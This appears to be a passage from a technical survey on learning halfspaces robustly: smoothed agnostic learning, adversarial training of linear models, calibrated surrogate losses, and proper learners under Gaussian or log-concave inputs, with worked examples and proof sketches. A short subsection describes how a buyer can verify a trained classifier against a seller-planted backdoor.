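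The proof constructs labels that hide the halfspace from every low-degree statistic. Start with a single Gaussian input x. For any degree m, linear programming duality gives

max E[T(x)g(x)] = min E|T(x) − p(x)|.

Here p, on the right, ranges over polynomials of degree at most m, and g, on the left, ranges over functions with values between −1 and 1 that are uncorrelated with all those polynomials. The left side cannot be larger, because E[Tg] = E[(T − p)g] ≤ E|T − p|. Duality shows that the two sides are equal.

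If no polynomial of degree m is within 2ε of T on average, then some function g with values in [−1, 1] is uncorrelated with every such polynomial and has E[Tg] > 2ε. If we label x positive with probability (1 + g(x))/2, the labels are also uncorrelated with these polynomials, but the noisy halfspace h(x + σz) has error (1 − E[Tg])/2 < 1/2 − ε.

The proof hides this one-dimensional problem along a random direction in d dimensions and fills the other directions with independent Gaussian noise. An SQ algorithm then needs either 2^(d^Ω(1)) queries or accuracy of about d^(−Ω(m)) to distinguish the labels from coin flips. A smoothed learner would distinguish them by finding a classifier with error below 1/2. So whenever polynomial regression fails at degree m, every other SQ algorithm of comparable complexity also fails on these labels.

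The remaining step is to show that T needs a high degree. Diakonikolas and Kane construct a distribution that matches the first k moments of a Gaussian but has almost no mass in evenly spaced gaps of width about 1/√k. Two halfspaces with thresholds at opposite ends of a gap agree on nearly all of this distribution but disagree on a noticeable share of Gaussian inputs. A polynomial of degree k has the same average under both distributions, so it cannot approximate both halfspaces well. Noise blurs the difference only when σ is at least comparable to the width of the gap, so the degree must be of order 1/σ².

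The log(1/ε) term comes from the step function's high-degree components. For constant σ, smoothing shrinks the component of odd degree k only by a factor exponential in k, and a polynomial of degree below k captures none of it.

For Gaussian inputs, the same paper shows that degree O(log(1/ε)/σ²) is enough for any class of classifiers. Even with generous parameters of σ = 0.5 and an approximation error of 0.01, the proof uses degree 41, and a polynomial of that degree in 100 variables has more than 10^35 coefficients. Diakonikolas and Kane leave open whether a polynomial-time learner could reach an error of O(opt_σ) + ε.

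### Flipping bits instead of adding Gaussian noise

Adding Gaussian noise to a string of signs doesn't give another string of signs, so Kou and Meka (2025), in *Smoothed Agnostic Learning of Halfspaces over the Hypercube*, instead flip each of the n signs independently with probability σ. For sub-Gaussian distributions over the strings, L_1 polynomial regression reaches error opt_σ + ε with n^poly(1/(σε)) examples. Earlier agnostic learners for sign strings needed special distributions, such as those with independent coordinates.

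A halfspace may depend mostly on a few coordinates, so the change in its score caused by the flips need not be nearly Gaussian. The proof therefore separates the large weights from the small ones. If a few large weights dominate, it approximates the halfspace directly as a function of those coordinates. Otherwise, the flips of the remaining coordinates add up to a nearly Gaussian change in the score, and the 2024 method applies.

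### Random and worst-case perturbations

An adversary can put its whole perturbation budget into the most harmful change, while random noise spreads it out. If a halfspace has 10,000 weights of 0.01 each and noise flips each input sign with probability 0.01, about 100 signs flip and the score varies with a standard deviation of about 0.2. An adversary that chooses which 100 signs to flip can move the score by 2.

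For a halfspace, a small γ-margin error still implies a small error under Gaussian noise, by the inequality for opt_σ. The converse also holds. Each example with signed distance at most σ contributes at least Φ(−1), about 0.16, to the error under noise, so the halfspace's robust error at radius σ is at most 6.3 times its error under noise.

This converse fails for general classifiers. A classifier could be wrong only in a tiny ball next to each input, which random noise would almost never hit but an adversary could always reach. Smoothed learners do not even guarantee low error under noise, because their guarantee is about error on the original inputs.

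Randomized smoothing can convert robustness to random noise into robustness to an adversary by taking a majority vote over a classifier's predictions on noisy copies of the input. If the classifier is wrong on noisy copies x + σz of an input x with probability q < 1/2, the majority vote gives the correct label for x at every point less than σ · Φ⁻¹(1 − q) away from x. For q = 2.3%, this distance is about 2σ.

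This suggests a robust version of the kernel method, again derived here. The learner adds Gaussian noise to its training inputs, runs the kernel method on them and outputs the learned classifier's vote. With σ = γ/√(8 ln(1/ε)), the best halfspace keeps a margin of γ/2 on all but an OPT_γ + ε fraction of the noisy examples. The learned classifier's error on noisy inputs is then at most about OPT_γ + 2ε, and the vote's robust error at radius σ is at most 6.3 times this error.

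The noise has length about σ√d, so the inputs stay in a ball of constant size only if d is at most of order 1/γ². In that range, an improper learner can return a robust classifier in time 2^Õ(1/γ), but the classifier is robust only at a smaller radius and its error may be several times the best error.

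## Adversarial training by gradient descent on linear models

Most of the algorithms described so far have been studied only in theory. In practice, people usually train robust classifiers by adversarial training. Each iteration replaces every training example with the perturbed version that maximizes the current classifier's loss, then takes a gradient step on these perturbed examples. Finding the worst perturbation is a hard optimization problem for neural networks, so practitioners approximate it, but for a halfspace the margin formula gives it exactly.

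### One step of adversarial training

Let ℓ be a loss that decreases with the score y⟨w, x⟩, such as the logistic loss ℓ(s) = log(1 + e^(−s)), also called cross-entropy. The adversary can lower the score by at most γ‖w‖_q, so the highest loss it can cause is

ℓ(y⟨w, x⟩ − γ‖w‖_q).

If ℓ is convex, this is a convex function of w. By Danskin's theorem, the learner can compute its gradient by treating the worst perturbation as fixed. Adversarial training of a halfspace is therefore gradient descent on a convex function.

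For L_∞ perturbations and the logistic loss, let sᵢ = yᵢ⟨w, xᵢ⟩ − γ‖w‖₁ be the worst score on example i. With n examples and step size a, one update is

w ← w + (a/n) Σ cᵢ(yᵢxᵢ − γ · sign(w)), where cᵢ = 1/(1 + e^(sᵢ)).

Here sign(w) is the vector of signs of the weights. For example, let w = (3, 4), γ = 0.4 and a = 1, with the single training example x = (0.5, 0.2) labeled +. The adversary moves x to (0.1, −0.2), where the score is −0.5, so c is 0.622 and w becomes (3.06, 3.88). An ordinary gradient step would have increased both weights, but the adversarial step reduces the second because the adversary can reverse the sign of the second coordinate.

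The term γ · sign(w) pulls every weight towards zero, like an L_1 penalty. But it is multiplied by cᵢ, so its effect fades once the examples are robustly correct.

### Separable data: from exponentially many steps to polynomially many

When the data are separable, ordinary gradient descent on the logistic loss also leads to a robust halfspace. The weight vector converges in direction to the halfspace with the largest L_2 margin, which we call γ*, but this can take a very long time.

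Suppose the only example is x = (1, 0) with label +, and training starts from w = (0, 5) with step size 1. Ordinary gradient descent never changes the second weight. The first weight grows logarithmically with the number of steps, because the gradient shrinks as the score rises. It must reach about 10.3 for a margin of 0.9, which takes about 30,000 steps. Adversarial training with an L_2 radius of 0.9 reaches that margin in seven steps, at w = (2.95, 1.29). The first perturbation moves x to (1, −0.9), and training on that point reduces the second weight.

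*Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* uses this example to show that ordinary gradient descent can need exponentially many steps. Starting from (0, c), it reaches margin γ after about e^(cγ/√(1−γ²)) steps by the calculation above. (The paper's theorem has the larger exponent c/(1 − γ), which seems to be an error, but the number of steps is exponential either way.)

The same paper proves that, for inputs of length at most 1, adversarial training at a radius γ < γ* reaches margin γ on all n examples in roughly n/(a(γ* − γ)²) steps. The step size a must be small when γ is close to γ*. The proof shows that the average loss under attack falls like (log t)²/t, where t is the number of steps. Once this average is below (ln 2)/n, every example has a loss below ln 2, the logistic loss at a score of zero, so the adversary cannot make the halfspace misclassify any of them.

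A robust version of the Perceptron has a shorter proof. Whenever an example has margin at most γ, it updates

w ← w + yx − γw/‖w‖₂,

leaving out the last term when w = 0. Let w* be the halfspace with margin γ*, scaled to length 1. Each update increases ⟨w, w*⟩ by at least γ* − γ. It also increases ‖w‖₂² by at most (1 + γ)², because the worst score was not positive. After T updates, T(γ* − γ) is therefore at most √T(1 + γ), which gives

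T ≤ ((1 + γ)/(γ* − γ))².

For γ* = 0.2 and γ = 0.1, this is 121 updates, compared with a bound of 100 for the online learner in the mistake-driven algorithm.

The gradient step is essential for these results. A learner could instead keep all the adversarial examples it has seen and, in each round, switch to an arbitrary halfspace that classifies them and the original data correctly. The paper proves that this can take exponentially many rounds in d, even with only two training points. In high dimension there are exponentially many directions that are far apart, and a counterexample to one need not rule out the others. The ellipsoid method also learns from counterexamples, but avoids this problem by always testing the centre of the remaining region.

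### Which margin adversarial training maximizes

Li, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, studied how fast w turns towards the direction with the largest margin. Under L_2 perturbations, the part of w perpendicular to that direction stays bounded while w keeps growing, so the error in direction shrinks as w grows.

In ordinary training, the length of w grows like log T over T steps. In adversarial training, each unit of length adds at most γ* − γ to the smallest worst-case score, so w must become much longer to reach the same loss. If the learner sets γ below γ* by an amount of order 1/√T, the length grows like √T, ignoring logarithms. At T = 10,000, log T is about 9 and √T is 100. But the learner must know γ* quite accurately to choose this radius. If it sets γ above γ*, no halfspace is robust on all the data, and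 training converges to a finite w that also minimizes the ordinary loss plus a multiple of ‖w‖_q.

For other norms, adversarial training does not simply maximize the L_p margin. Li and colleagues proved that w converges in direction to the solution of

minimize ‖w‖₂ subject to yᵢ⟨w, xᵢ⟩ ≥ γ‖w‖_q + 1 for every i.

The solution is the halfspace whose boundary is as far as possible, in L_2 distance, from the L_p balls of radius γ around the examples. The distance is L_2 because the size of a gradient descent step is measured in that norm.

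For example, take the single input (1, 0.5) with label +. Ordinary training converges to the direction (1, 0.5), whose L_∞ margin is 0.83. Training against L_∞ perturbations of radius 0.2 subtracts 0.2 from both coordinates and converges to the direction (0.8, 0.3), whose margin is 0.86. At radius 0.5, the second weight becomes zero and the halfspace reaches the largest possible L_∞ margin, which is 1. In general, the halfspace that training converges to approaches the one with the largest L_p margin as the radius γ approaches that margin. For these norms, the proved convergence rate is only of order (log n)/(log T).

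### Noisy labels and the logistic loss

*Provable Robustness of Adversarial Training for Learning Halfspaces with Noise* (Zou, Frei and Gu, 2021) gave the first guarantees for adversarial training with arbitrary label errors. It shows that if every input, including the mislabeled ones, is at least γ₀ from the boundary of the best halfspace, adversarial training with the logistic loss reaches a robust error of order OPT/(νγ₀) at radius (1 − ν)γ₀, ignoring logarithmic factors. An earlier section showed a similar guarantee for the hinge loss with no assumption about the inputs.

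Their other results replace the margin with conditions on the input distribution. The density of every two-dimensional projection must be at most a constant everywhere and at least a positive constant near the origin. Log-concave distributions with variance 1 in every direction, including Gaussians, satisfy both conditions. Under these conditions, the probability that an input lies within L_2 distance t of a given boundary through the origin is of order t for small t.

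Under these conditions, adversarial training with the logistic loss has a robust error at radius γ of order

√OPT_γ for L_2 perturbations,

d^(1/4)·√OPT_γ + d^(1/2)·OPT_γ for L_∞ perturbations,

ignoring logarithms. The proof compares the learned w with ρw*, where w* is the best halfspace, scaled to ‖w*‖_q = 1, and ρ is a large number. For any τ > 0, the examples fall into three groups:

- The adversary succeeds against w* on a share OPT_γ of the examples. Each can have a loss of order ρ.
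- On other examples, the worst score under w* is between 0 and τ. Their loss is at most ln 2, and under L_2 they make up a share of order γ + τ.
- The remaining examples have a loss of at most e^(−ρτ), which is negligible if ρ is a little larger than 1/τ.

The average loss of ρw* is therefore of order OPT_γ/τ + γ + τ, up to logarithms. For every halfspace, a fraction of inputs of order γ lies within distance γ of the boundary, so γ is at most of order OPT_γ. Choosing τ = √OPT_γ gives a total of order √OPT_γ. Adversarial training finds a w whose average loss is nearly as low, and the loss is at least ln 2 on each input where w makes a robust error.

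The extra factors of d under L_∞ come from the second group. When ‖w*‖₁ = 1, the standard deviation of the score is ‖w*‖₂, which can be as small as 1/√d, so the second group's share of examples can be as large as √d(γ + τ). Ignoring constants and logarithms, for d = 784 and OPT_γ = 0.8%, the L_∞ bound is about 0.7, which is worse than guessing, and the L_2 bound is about 0.09.

The theorem also assumes that ‖x‖_p ≤ 1. For p = 2 in high dimension, this contradicts the density conditions, under which inputs have length about √d. The result still seems to hold for Gaussian inputs. The proof uses the bound mainly to limit the loss in the first group, and Gaussian scores are so rarely large that dropping the bound adds only a logarithmic factor there. The numbers of examples and steps stay polynomial in d.

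### A bounded loss improves the error

The square root arises because the logistic loss, like the hinge loss, has no upper limit, so a few wrong labels far from the boundary can outweigh many correct ones near it. Zou and colleagues therefore also analysed a loss that levels off on both sides:

ℓ(s) = e^(−s/γ) if s > 0,

ℓ(s) = 2 − e^(s/γ) if s ≤ 0.

The loss has a slope close to zero except at scores within a few multiples of γ of the boundary. The algorithm takes one fresh example at a time, perturbs it, takes a gradient step and rescales w to ‖w‖_q = 1. It reaches a robust error of order OPT_γ under L_2 perturbations and d^(1/4) · ‖w*‖₂^(1/2) · OPT_γ under L_∞ perturbations. The factor multiplying OPT_γ in the L_∞ bound is a constant if w* has equal weight on all coordinates, and d^(1/4) if it has only one nonzero coordinate.

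The loss is not convex, so gradient descent could get stuck. The proof for L_2 shows that each step turns w towards w* on average as long as the angle between them is more than a constant times γ. Only inputs near the boundary of w affect the step much. When the angle is large, most of these inputs are far from the boundary of w*, so their correct labels all push w towards w*. The wrong labels push w away, but there are too few of them to cancel this. Once the angle is of order γ, w and w* disagree on a fraction of inputs of order γ, which is also the order of OPT_γ.

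This argument works only when few labels are wrong. Under L_2, the ordinary error of w* can be at most of order γ, so the theorem does not cover a problem with 10% wrong labels and an attack radius of 0.01. Under L_∞, the ordinary error can be at most of order γ/d and the radius at most of order d^(−3/4). For d = 784, ignoring constants, the radius can be at most about 0.007, with fewer than one wrong label in 100,000. For Gaussian and log-concave inputs, other algorithms reach OPT_γ + ε instead of a multiple of OPT_γ, as the next section explains.

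### Why no convex loss is calibrated

Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020), in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, proved that no convex loss is calibrated for the robust error of halfspaces under L_2 perturbations. A loss is calibrated if, for each input separately and every probability of a positive label, bringing the expected loss close to its minimum also brings the expected robust error close to its minimum.

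The proof uses an input whose label is a fair coin flip. If the score s is more than γ from zero, the robust error is 1/2, because the adversary cannot change the prediction and one of the two labels matches it. If s is within γ of zero, the robust error is 1. A calibrated loss must therefore be higher on average for scores near zero than for scores farther away. But the average loss is (ℓ(s) + ℓ(−s))/2, which is minimized at s = 0 when ℓ is convex.

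The next table gives ℓ(s) + ℓ(−s) for four losses. The last two are the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(s−1)) and the ramp loss, which falls linearly from 1 at s = 0 to 0 at s = 2.

| Loss | s = 0 | s = 0.1 | s = 0.5 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge, max(0, 1 − s) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Logistic | 1.386 | 1.389 | 1.448 | 1.627 |
| Shifted sigmoid | 1.462 | 1.461 | 1.440 | 1.381 |
| Shifted ramp | 2 | 1.95 | 1.75 | 1.5 |

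Adversarial training with a convex loss has the same problem, since for ‖w‖₂ = 1 it only replaces ℓ(s) with ℓ(s − γ), which is still convex. But the shifted sigmoid and ramp losses are calibrated at γ = 0.1. A short calculation with Bao and colleagues' criterion shows that the nonconvex loss of Zou and colleagues is also calibrated there once the attack shifts it by γ.

The original proof used a wrong definition of calibration, but the result still held after the correction. *A Finer Calibration Analysis for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) also proves the result and extends it to neural networks.

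In experiments, calibration did not predict which loss worked best. Bao and colleagues trained linear classifiers to distinguish the digit 0 from each other digit at γ = 0.1. The sigmoid loss, which is calibrated, had a higher robust error than the hinge loss in seven of the nine tasks. The ramp loss did about as well as the hinge loss or better in every task, but its shift was 0.5, outside the range of 0.9 to 1.1 that their theorem requires for calibration at this radius. The logistic loss was the worst in eight tasks.

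### Why some convex methods succeed anyway

Calibration must hold for every distribution, and the counterexample requires labels that are close to coin flips. Convex methods with guarantees either rule out such labels or have a larger error. On separable data, every label is certain, and the two-slope loss assumes a margin and the same flip probability at every input. Bao and colleagues also proved that if the more likely label always has a probability of at least (1 + ξ)/2, the hinge loss is calibrated for any ξ > 0, and the logistic loss is calibrated if ξ > tanh(γ/2). At γ = 0.1, the logistic loss is calibrated if this probability is always above 52.5%.

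The logistic guarantee of Zou and colleagues allows coin-flip labels, but it does not ensure the lowest possible error. At a single input, the logistic loss is minimized by a score within γ of zero only if the less likely label has a probability of at least 1/(1 + e^γ). Every classifier has at least this much error at such an input, so the robust error of 1 from a score within γ of zero is at most 1 + e^γ times the minimum, or about 2.1 times at γ = 0.1. The lack of calibration therefore weakens the guarantee only slightly, since it already allows a multiple of OPT_γ.

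Minimizing a calibrated loss can give a bad halfspace. Calibration concerns the best w for each input separately, while the learner must choose one w for all of them. The two-slope loss is calibrated under Massart noise, but its minimizer misclassifies 40% of the inputs in the 60–40 example.

Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021), in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses*, proved that this problem affects every continuous loss that depends only on the score. A loss is consistent if minimizing it over all halfspaces always gives the lowest robust error. For each such loss, they constructed a distribution on the unit disc in which the labels follow a halfspace w*, with noise that flips some labels more often than others. The best halfspace is still w*, but a different one minimizes the loss. Nonconvex losses and adversarial training fail in the same way. However, calibrated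 losses are consistent if some halfspace has zero robust error.

A learner that can choose any function does better than one limited to halfspaces, because it can fit each region separately. Even then, no convex loss is consistent for every distribution. Suppose the positive and negative inputs are both uniform on the same ball of radius γ. A function that equals −1/n at the centre and 1/n everywhere else has a convex loss close to the minimum when n is large. But the adversary can get every input misclassified by moving it to or from the centre, so the robust error is 1, while a constant classifier has an error of 1/2.

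Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, describes such cases as atypical. If the inputs have a density, a convex loss that is consistent without an adversary is also consistent under attack exactly when the best robust classifier is essentially unique. The paper also bounds how fast the robust error converges. Suppose that after the adversary's best attack, one label has probability at least 1/2 + κ at every input. For the hinge loss, the excess robust error is then at most the excess loss under attack divided by 2κ. This condition on the label probabilities is stricter than Massart noise, because the attack can move positive and negative examples to the same point and make both labels equally likely there, even if the original data had no such points.

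## Accurate and robust learning when the data are Gaussian or log-concave

When the inputs are Gaussian, a learner doesn't need to search for a robust halfspace, because every halfspace is robust on most inputs. Suppose the d coordinates are independent Gaussians with variance 1. If the halfspace's weight vector w has length 1, the score ⟨w, x⟩ is also Gaussian with variance 1, so its density is at most 0.4. An L_2 adversary of radius r can change the prediction only when the score is within r of the threshold. This happens with probability at most 0.8r whatever the value of d, or 0.8% at r = 0.01.

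The boundary volume of a classifier f at radius r is the probability that an input lies within distance r of a point that f labels differently. An attack succeeds only if f mislabels the input or gives a different label to some point within distance r of it. The robust risk is therefore at most the ordinary error plus the boundary volume. If opt is the smallest ordinary error of any halfspace, a learner that returns a halfspace with error opt + ε achieves a robust risk of at most opt + ε + 0.8r.

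Isotropic log-concave distributions behave in the same way. A distribution is log-concave if the logarithm of its density is concave, as it is for Gaussians and the uniform distribution on a cube. It is isotropic if it has mean zero and variance 1 in every direction. Under a distribution with both properties, the score has a density of at most 1, so a halfspace has a boundary volume of at most 2r.

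The remaining problem is ordinary agnostic learning, which is NP-hard for arbitrary inputs but not for Gaussian or log-concave ones. However, the fastest known learners do not return a halfspace, and their output can be far less robust than a halfspace.

### Why an accurate polynomial can be fragile

These learners use L_1 polynomial regression, as in smoothed learning. They fit a degree-k polynomial p to the labels and predict sign(p(x) − t). The error is at most opt + ε if some degree-k polynomial differs from the best halfspace by O(ε) on average. Smoothed learning needed noise to soften the halfspace's jump, but here the jump adds little to the average approximation error because few inputs lie near it.

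Suppose p has degree k and follows the jump from −1 to 1 for scores between −W and W. Its transition has width about W/k and may contain only a fraction ε of the inputs, so W/k must be at most about ε. Outside [−W, W], p can grow like the k-th power of the score, and the Gaussian tail, of order e^(−W²/2), outweighs this growth only if W² is at least of order k. Together, these two conditions give k ≈ 1/ε².

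The running time is d^O(1/ε²) for Gaussian inputs and d^Õ(1/ε²) for isotropic log-concave inputs with sub-Gaussian tails. For log-concave inputs with heavier tails, Racca and colleagues use a polynomial of degree e^O(1/ε). The algorithm is far from practical even for Gaussian inputs. At d = 100 and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, the polynomial p has degree 100 and about 10^59 coefficients.

As with the kernel method, a low error does not make the output robust. *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals*, by Jane Lange and Arsen Vasilyan, gives a simple example of a fragile polynomial, the product of many coordinates. Take

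sign(x₁ · x₂ · … · x₁₀₀).

The label changes whenever one coordinate changes sign, so an input lies within r of the boundary if any of its 100 coordinates is within r of zero. At r = 0.01, each coordinate is farther than r from zero with probability 0.992, and all 100 are with probability 0.992^100, or about 45%. The boundary volume is therefore about 55%, compared with 0.8% for a halfspace through the origin.

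This product is a poor approximation to any halfspace, but an accurate polynomial can be just as fragile. Let δ = 0.00001 and consider the sign of

x₁ · (x₂² − δ²) · … · (x₁₀₁² − δ²).

The classifier agrees with the halfspace sign(x₁) unless one of the other coordinates lies within δ of zero, which happens for less than 0.1% of inputs. These exceptions form 100 thin slabs, and about 55% of inputs are within 0.01 of a slab.

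### Correcting isolated labels

Lange and Vasilyan limit the boundary volume by adding three steps to polynomial regression. They constrain the regression, combine several thresholds, and correct the labels of isolated points. The last step determines what the other two must achieve.

All three steps use random noise as a substitute for the adversary. Let z be a vector of independent Gaussians with variance 1. The local noise sensitivity of a classifier g at x is

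φ(x) = Pr[g(x + 10rz) ≠ g(x)].

For a halfspace, φ is at most 1/2, because the noise pushes the score away from the boundary at least half the time. With Gaussian inputs, the average of φ is at most about 3.2r for a halfspace, but almost 1/2 for the product of 100 coordinates at r = 0.01.

The corrector computes φ(x). It returns −g(x) if φ(x) is above 0.8 and g(x) otherwise, so it changes a label only where most of the surrounding points have the opposite label.

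Suppose φ(x) is at most 0.1 and the adversary moves x to a point x′ within distance r. Since the noise has standard deviation 10r, this shift changes the probability of any event by at most 0.05. At least 85% of the noisy copies of x′ therefore have the label g(x). If g(x′) = g(x), then φ(x′) is at most 0.15 and the corrector keeps the label. If g(x′) is the opposite label, then φ(x′) is at least 0.85 and the corrector reverses it. Either way, the corrector gives x′ the label g(x), so the corrected classifier is robust at x.

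In the slab example, the corrector repairs all the slabs except where |x₁| is below about 0.084. There, the noise often crosses the halfspace's boundary too, so φ stays below 0.8. The boundary volume at r = 0.01 falls from about 55% to about 4%.

How well the corrector works depends on two properties of g. The first is its noise sensitivity, which is the average of φ. By Markov's inequality, the share of inputs with φ above 0.1 is at most ten times this average. The second is its isolation probability, Pr[φ(x) > 0.8], which is the share of labels that the corrector changes. The earlier steps must therefore produce a classifier with noise sensitivity O(r + ε), isolation probability O(ε) and error opt + O(ε).

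### Constrained regression and four thresholds

For a real-valued polynomial p, the corresponding local noise sensitivity is

φ_p(x) = ½ · E|p(x) − p(x + 10rz)|.

The learner minimizes the average of |p(x) − y| subject to two constraints:

- the average of φ_p(x) is at most 100r + ε;
- the average of 10 · max(0, φ_p(x) − 0.6) is at most ε.

Both constraints are convex, because φ_p is an average of absolute values of linear functions of the coefficients. The second constraint replaces the isolation probability, which is not convex. The quantity averaged in the second constraint is at least 1 for every input with φ_p(x) ≥ 0.7, so few inputs can have such a high value.

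The best halfspace satisfies both constraints, and a polynomial close enough to it satisfies them up to O(ε), so the constraints do not exclude a good solution. This polynomial must be accurate on noisy inputs as well as on the original ones. Adding Gaussian noise to a log-concave distribution gives another log-concave distribution, so the same approximation works for both kinds of input.

The learner must then choose a threshold t. If t is drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, sign(p − t) has low enough error, noise sensitivity and isolation probability on average. But there may be no single threshold that does well on all three, since the thresholds that give a low error may also give a high noise sensitivity.

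Lange and Vasilyan solve this by drawing 100/ε² random thresholds and treating each as a point in three-dimensional space, with the three quantities as coordinates. The average of these points meets all three targets, and by Carathéodory's theorem it is also a weighted average of at most four of them. The algorithm finds four suitable thresholds and their weights by solving a small linear program for every group of four. At ε = 0.1 there are up to 10^16 groups, but a single linear program over all the thresholds would also work, since a corner solution of a program with four constraints has at most four nonzero weights.

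To turn the four thresholds into one classifier, the learner picks a random unit vector u and cuts the space into four parts according to the value of ⟨u, x⟩. Each part uses one threshold and has probability equal to that threshold's weight. In high dimension, the projection of any sufficiently large set of inputs onto a random direction is close to Gaussian, provided the set's mean is nearly perpendicular to that direction. The learner therefore estimates the relevant means and picks u at random from the directions perpendicular to them. If a threshold has weight w, its part then contains about a fraction w of the inputs that the threshold misclassifies, and about a fraction w of those on which it is robust.

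The corrector runs separately within each part. Inputs within r of one of the three cuts may not be robust, which adds at most 6r to the boundary volume. Using a separate part for each of the 100/ε² thresholds would create far too many cuts.

### What the guarantee covers

The final classifier has error opt + O(ε) and boundary volume O(r + ε). The running time is d^Õ(1/ε²), as for ordinary polynomial regression. The abstract and the formal theorem give the boundary volume as O(r + ε), but the informal theorem gives it as O(r). The difference matters when r is much smaller than ε. At r = 0.001 and ε = 0.05, a halfspace through the origin has a boundary volume of 0.08%, while the guarantee is of order 5%.

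The formal theorem also requires ε to be at least d^(−1/7), because of the random projection. For ε = 0.1, the dimension d must be at least ten million. When d is smaller, a learner could meet this condition by adding independent Gaussian coordinates to every input, but its running time would then depend on the larger dimension.

The constants are large too. The proof allows a noise sensitivity of 200r after rounding, and Markov's inequality multiplies this by ten, so the bound on the boundary volume is about 2,000r, which is informative only for r below 0.0005. Much of this is avoidable for Gaussian inputs, because the halfspace's noise sensitivity is then at most 3.2r, while the regression allows 100r. A tighter constraint in the regression would reduce the bound to about 35r, plus a term of order ε.

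Predictions are also slow. The corrector has to average over a set of noise vectors large enough to work for every input at once, so labeling a single input can take time d^Õ(1/ε²).

### Checking robustness without trusting the trainer

The classifier's fixed structure also helps protect someone who buys a trained model from a backdoor, a hidden pattern of small perturbations that the seller has planted to change the model's predictions. In general, no efficient test can distinguish a robust model from one with a backdoor, but Lange and Vasilyan show that a buyer can check the output of their algorithm one input at a time.

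The seller supplies the polynomial, the four thresholds, the vector u and the positions of the cuts. The verifier builds the classifier from these numbers and rejects if the result differs from the model it received. Given an input x, the verifier computes φ(x) for the relevant threshold and accepts if φ(x) is low enough and x is more than r from every cut. By the argument for the corrector, no perturbation of length r or less can change the label of an accepted input, even if the seller chose the numbers maliciously. If the seller ran the algorithm honestly, the verifier accepts all but a fraction O(r + ε) of inputs.

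This corollary assumes that P = BPP, the conjecture that any problem a randomized algorithm can solve efficiently can also be solved efficiently without randomness. The assumption provides a deterministic way to estimate φ, so that the check never fails. Without the assumption, the buyer can build the classifier with freshly drawn noise vectors, and the guarantee holds except with a small probability over that draw. The check does not establish that the classifier is accurate in either case, but the buyer can test this on a few labeled examples.

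### Returning a halfspace

A proper learner needs no corrector, since its output is a halfspace. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2021), in *Agnostic Proper Learning of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals*, gave the first one for Gaussian inputs with a running time comparable to that of polynomial regression, namely

d^O(1/ε⁴) + (1/ε)^O(1/ε⁶).

Tikhonov and Vasilyan (2026), in *Proper Agnostic Learning of Functions of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals*, reduced this to

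d^O(1/ε²) + (1/ε)^O(1/ε^2.5).

Both algorithms fit a polynomial P to learn which directions matter, then discard it. Let ∇P(x) be the vector of slopes of P at x, and let M(P) be the average of ∇P(x)∇P(x)ᵀ. For a unit vector u, the number uᵀM(P)u is the average squared slope of P in the direction u. The eigenvectors of M(P) with large eigenvalues span a subspace V, and the algorithms search V for the best halfspace.

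The 2021 algorithm fits P by least squares, which requires P to have a high degree. Under a Gaussian, the best degree-k approximation to a step has mean squared error of order 1/√k, so the root mean squared error falls to ε only at a degree of about 1/ε⁴. The average absolute error is also of order 1/√k, so a degree of about 1/ε² is enough to reduce it to ε.

Tikhonov and Vasilyan therefore use the logistic loss, which grows only linearly. They minimize

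E[log(1 + e^(−yP(x)))] + E[P(x)²]/128 + ν · tr(M(P)^(1/2))

over polynomials of degree O(1/ε²), with ν of order ε^1.5. The last term contains the sum of the square roots of the eigenvalues of M(P), which penalizes polynomials that vary in many directions. If the eigenvalues add up to 1, this sum is 1 when P varies in a single direction and 10 when it varies equally in 100.

The penalty keeps V small. V contains the eigenvectors with eigenvalues of at least η, where η is of order ε², and each of them adds at least √η to the sum. The zero polynomial has an objective of ln 2, so the penalty on the minimizer is at most ln 2. The dimension of V is therefore at most

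ln 2/(ν√η),

which is of order 1/ε^2.5.

The subspace V must also contain the weight vector of a good halfspace. Let f be the best halfspace, and suppose that its weight vector w lies partly outside V, along a unit vector ξ perpendicular to V. If we replace the part of x along ξ with a random Gaussian number z, then for each value of z, f becomes a halfspace h_z with its weight vector in V, because z only shifts the threshold. Let f_V be the average of h_z over z.

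If f matched the labels much better than f_V does, the difference f − f_V would be correlated with y. P cannot already account for this correlation, because it has almost no slope along ξ, while f − f_V averages to zero along ξ. Adding to P a small multiple of a polynomial close to f − f_V would then lower the logistic loss. The penalty would rise only slightly, because f − f_V depends on just two directions. This contradicts the choice of P as the minimizer, so

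E[(f − f_V)y] ≤ ε.

At least one h_z does as well as the average, so some halfspace in V has an error within ε/2 of the best.

Finally, the learner covers V with a grid of (1/ε)^O(1/ε^2.5) halfspaces and picks the one with the fewest errors on fresh examples. At ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, V has about 316 dimensions and the grid has 10^316 halfspaces, compared with 10^1,000,000 for the 2021 algorithm. The exponent of d falls from 10,000 to 100.

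Racca and colleagues also give a proper learner that needs d^O(1/ε²) examples. Theirs is differentially private, meaning that replacing one training example hardly changes the distribution of its output. It searches a subspace of O(1/ε⁴) dimensions.

### Minimizing the robust error directly

A halfspace with error opt + ε has robust risk at most opt + ε + 0.8r, but the best robust risk, OPT_r, can be as low as opt. The learner can close this gap for L_2 perturbations by choosing the grid halfspace with the lowest robust error on the fresh examples. We derive the proof below ourselves rather than taking it from a published theorem.

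Let sign(⟨w, x⟩ − t) be the halfspace with the lowest robust risk, and define

f₊(x) = sign(⟨w, x⟩ − t − r) and f₋(x) = sign(⟨w, x⟩ − t + r).

The halfspace is robustly correct on a positive example if f₊ = 1 and on a negative one if f₋ = −1. Its robust risk is therefore

½ + ¼ · E[f₋ − f₊] − ¼ · E[y(f₊ + f₋)].

We average f₊ and f₋ over ξ, as before. The first expectation stays the same. The bound for f_V holds for every halfspace, so the second falls by at most 2ε. So for some z, the formula's value for the two shifted halfspaces is at most OPT_r + ε/2.

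These two halfspaces are the shifts by r of a single halfspace in V. Its weight vector is the projection of w onto V, which has length at most 1, so the adversary can change its score by at most r. The halfspace's robust risk is therefore at most OPT_r + ε/2. With a slightly finer grid, the learner achieves robust risk OPT_r + ε with running time of the same order as Tikhonov and Vasilyan's algorithm.

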